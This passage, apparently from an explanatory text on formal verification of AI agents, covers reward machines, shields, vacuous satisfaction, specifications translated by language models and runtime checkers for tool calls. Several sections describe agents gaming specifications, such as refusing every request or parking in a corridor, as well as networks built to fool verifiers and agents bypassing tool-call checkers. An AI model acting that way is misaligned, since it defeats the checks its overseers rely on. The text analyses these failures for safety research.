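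Umili and colleagues use the term "unremovable reasoning shortcuts" for wrong mappings from observations to symbols that still fit the training task. Their algorithm finds these in under a second, while a brute-force search takes about seven minutes. An average of 27.3 mappings fitted each task in their first group, and 6 fitted each task in the second, which also included items to avoid. If a mapping swaps the labels for lava and the pickaxe, it does no harm while the agent performs the task it was trained on. But if an engineer then uses the same labels to verify "never touch the lava", the proof will establish only that the agent never touches the pickaxe. Engineers can run the algorithm before training to find which symbols the task doesn't distinguish.

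Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the labels and the machine together. Their agents generally did better than agents with recurrent networks on the same kinds of grid, but they assumed in their experiments that the number of symbols was known. The learned symbols have no fixed meaning, because we can swap any two of them and adjust the machine's transitions without changing any reward. To prove anything about stairs, an engineer would first have to identify which symbol, if any, stands for them.

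*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers a reward machine from an agent's behaviour instead of its rewards. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. In a known finite environment, histories of up to $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps contain enough information for this inference, where $u_{\max}$ is a limit on the number of machine states. For 240 environment states and four machine states, that is 3,840 steps. Several machines can explain the same behaviour, so the inferred machine may differ from the one the designer intended. It also can't serve as an independent standard for the agent, since it would include any fault in the agent's behaviour.

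Labelled examples remove much of this ambiguity. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a labelling function on recorded runs with known labels, and the agent then calculates its own rewards for new tasks. The paper compares this method with a network that predicts the rewards of whole tasks directly. On tasks with a simulated robot arm, that network predicted high rewards for its policies, but their rewards under the true labels were close to zero. Agents with separately learned labels performed much better, although on one task they still averaged only 0.61 out of a possible 1. An agent's own count of its successes is therefore poor evidence unless somebody has checked the labels independently.

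### Where the environment departs from the model

The robust shields described earlier use probability ranges that account for a wheel slipping somewhat more often than expected, but not for a transition missing from the model, such as the push from the trolley, or a fact that the state doesn't record.

In the deadline example, the last move to desk B failed 40% of the time, and the one-in-9,500 chance of ten failures in a row assumed that failures are independent. Letting the failure rate range from 0.35 to 0.45 raises the worst case to about one in 2,900. But if the failures happen because a box blocks the desk all day on 40% of days, the average failure rate is the same and every attempt on those days fails. The environment then isn't Markov in the states the engineer chose, because the outcome of the next attempt depends on whether the box is there, which those states don't include. Adding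 "box at desk B" to the state solves the problem, but the engineer has to think of it first. A range from 0 to 1 would also cover the box, but then no policy could guarantee a delivery.

Training in a simulator makes errors in the model more dangerous, because optimisation tends to lead the agent to the places where the model is too favourable. If the simulator leaves out a loose carpet on one route, that route looks faster than it is, so the trained policy will use it on every trip. A policy that chose its routes at random would rarely cross the carpet.

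A monitor can compare the real environment with the model while the robot runs. If the robot moves to a state that is impossible in the model, the proof no longer applies, and the robot can stop or hand over control. This works only if stopping is safe and the impossible move wasn't the fall itself. Wrong probabilities take longer to notice because a single slip is compatible with almost any slip rate.

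### The policy that actually runs

A proof about a network doesn't cover that network after retraining, and it may not even cover the same weights on another computer. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows that a network can be deliberately designed to behave one way under a verifier's arithmetic and another way when deployed. Ordinary rounding can also change an agent's action when two actions have nearly equal scores. The remedy is to require a gap between the scores that is larger than any possible rounding error.

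### A robot that refuses every request

Suppose the robot can accept or refuse each request, and the manager wants it to keep its promises to desk B:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{accepted}_B \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,d_B).$$

A robot that refuses every request satisfies this formula on every run, because the condition before the arrow is never true. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A robot that accepts requests but gets stuck in 5% of runs satisfies the formula with probability 0.95. Any method that correctly maximises the satisfaction probability will therefore select the robot that refuses.

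A standard check replaces part of the formula with "false" and verifies the policy again. Replacing $\mathbf{F}\,d_B$ gives $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{accepted}_B$. A policy that still passes has met the original requirement without making any deliveries. The check would miss a robot that serves one request and then refuses all the others.

A formula is safer when the robot can't control the condition before the arrow. In strong fairness, that condition is the occupants' requests. But if the robot never comes, the occupants of desk B may stop asking, and strong fairness then requires nothing of the robot. The manager therefore needs the stronger formula $\mathbf{G}(r_B \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,d_B)$.

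An agent can also satisfy its specification and still fail at its task by making an assumption about the environment false. For example, the specification might be "if the corridor is clear infinitely often, the robot delivers infinitely often". A robot that parks in the corridor forever satisfies this without making any more deliveries, because the corridor is never clear again.

### Specifications written from English

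Most people can't write these formulas, and Shehab and colleagues note that reward machines written by hand are prone to errors too. Language models can translate a description into a reward machine. Li and colleagues tried this in an appendix to their paper. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 a description of a grid world, a list of its symbols and an English description of the reward. Each model translated each of four tasks five times.

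GPT-4o translated three of the four task descriptions correctly every time but got the fourth wrong every time. In that task, the agent must visit six objects in a partly fixed order. The correct machine has ten states and 18 transitions, and each wrong answer differed from it by a single transition, which changed the reward function. The newer o3 was right in all 20 attempts. Both models have since been superseded, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models, and four tasks are too few to estimate how often a model mistranslates a new description.

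The descriptions were also unusually careful. One specifies that the agent gets the reward "only" at the final step and may then repeat the whole sequence. A manager who asks for "parcels delivered promptly and fairly" has not yet decided such details. Even experts can be inconsistent in English. Li and colleagues describe their safety task in one place as visiting red, then blue, then green, and in another as red, then green, then blue, so a perfect translator would produce two different machines.

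Li and colleagues checked every machine by hand, which becomes difficult as machines grow. A program can help by running two independently translated machines on the same labels and searching for a trace on which their rewards differ. For two machines with ten states each, there are at most 100 pairs of states to explore. If the program finds a difference, it can show the shortest such trace to the manager, who only has to decide whether that run deserves a reward. The comparison misses any misunderstanding that both translations share, so the manager should also judge some traces on which they agree.

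### Can proof reach general agents?

In the office, an engineer can list the states and name the stairs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for much more capable systems. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the office, these are the MDP, the formula and the model checker. The world model can include uncertainty, and the proof may give an upper bound on the probability of harm. The case for the proposal is that tests are weak evidence about a system whose mistakes could be catastrophic, because they cover only the situations somebody has tried.

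Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs of this kind will not give strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and connecting it to a physical system requires an approximate model and approximate measurements. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve biological and social processes that nobody can model in enough detail. A proof about a physical machine is also harder to check than one in mathematics, because someone has to inspect the machine to confirm that it still matches its description. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

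Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to its critics in 2025. She argued that the approach offers guarantees relative to a model, not certainty about reality, and that people can examine and improve the model's assumptions, as engineers do for other safety-critical systems.

This reply answers the charge that the proposal confuses the model with the world, but it doesn't settle whether a good enough model is possible. The model has to allow everything that could happen and still rule out enough for some useful policy to be provably safe. Widening the range for the blocked desk to the full interval from 0 to 1 made the model true but left nothing to prove. Engineers may be able to satisfy both conditions for a chemical plant or a robot in a fenced area. For an agent that writes to strangers, the model would have to predict how people react, and "harm" has no labelling function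 that anyone could check. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a proof for a general agent. However, Dickson's argument rests on the difficulty of modelling, not on a mathematical impossibility result, so it doesn't rule out useful proofs about narrower questions.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

One narrower question is whether an agent built on a language model follows a fixed rule about its actions. Such an agent acts by calling tools, for example to read a database or send an email. The rule "don't open customer records before the user has logged in" is a safety property:

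$$\neg\text{open}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{login}.$$

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that checks temporal rules while the model is generating a tool call. It translates the rules into logic, uses an automatic solver to detect calls that would break them, and makes the model generate a permitted call instead. The guarantee covers the sequence of calls and holds for any language model, because it doesn't depend on how the model selects calls. For the same reason, it proves nothing about the model itself, which might generate a forbidden call at every step if the system weren't there.

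*Pro2Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) aims to intervene earlier. It learns a Markov chain from records of an agent's past runs, calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and steps in when that probability is too high. The calculation is exact for the learned chain, but the chain only summarises past behaviour, so a new kind of request or a new version of the language model can make the chain inaccurate.

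Both systems act as shields, so they can block a forbidden call but can't make an agent finish its work. They also depend on every action passing through the checker. An agent that can run its own programs may be able to open the records without calling the tool named in the rule.

The name of a tool call is exact and needs no camera to read, so it is easier to label than the call's content. A checker can detect that the agent is sending an email, but a rule against emailing confidential information needs a second program to decide what is confidential. If that program misses a paraphrased customer record, the checker will approve the email and its proof will still be valid.
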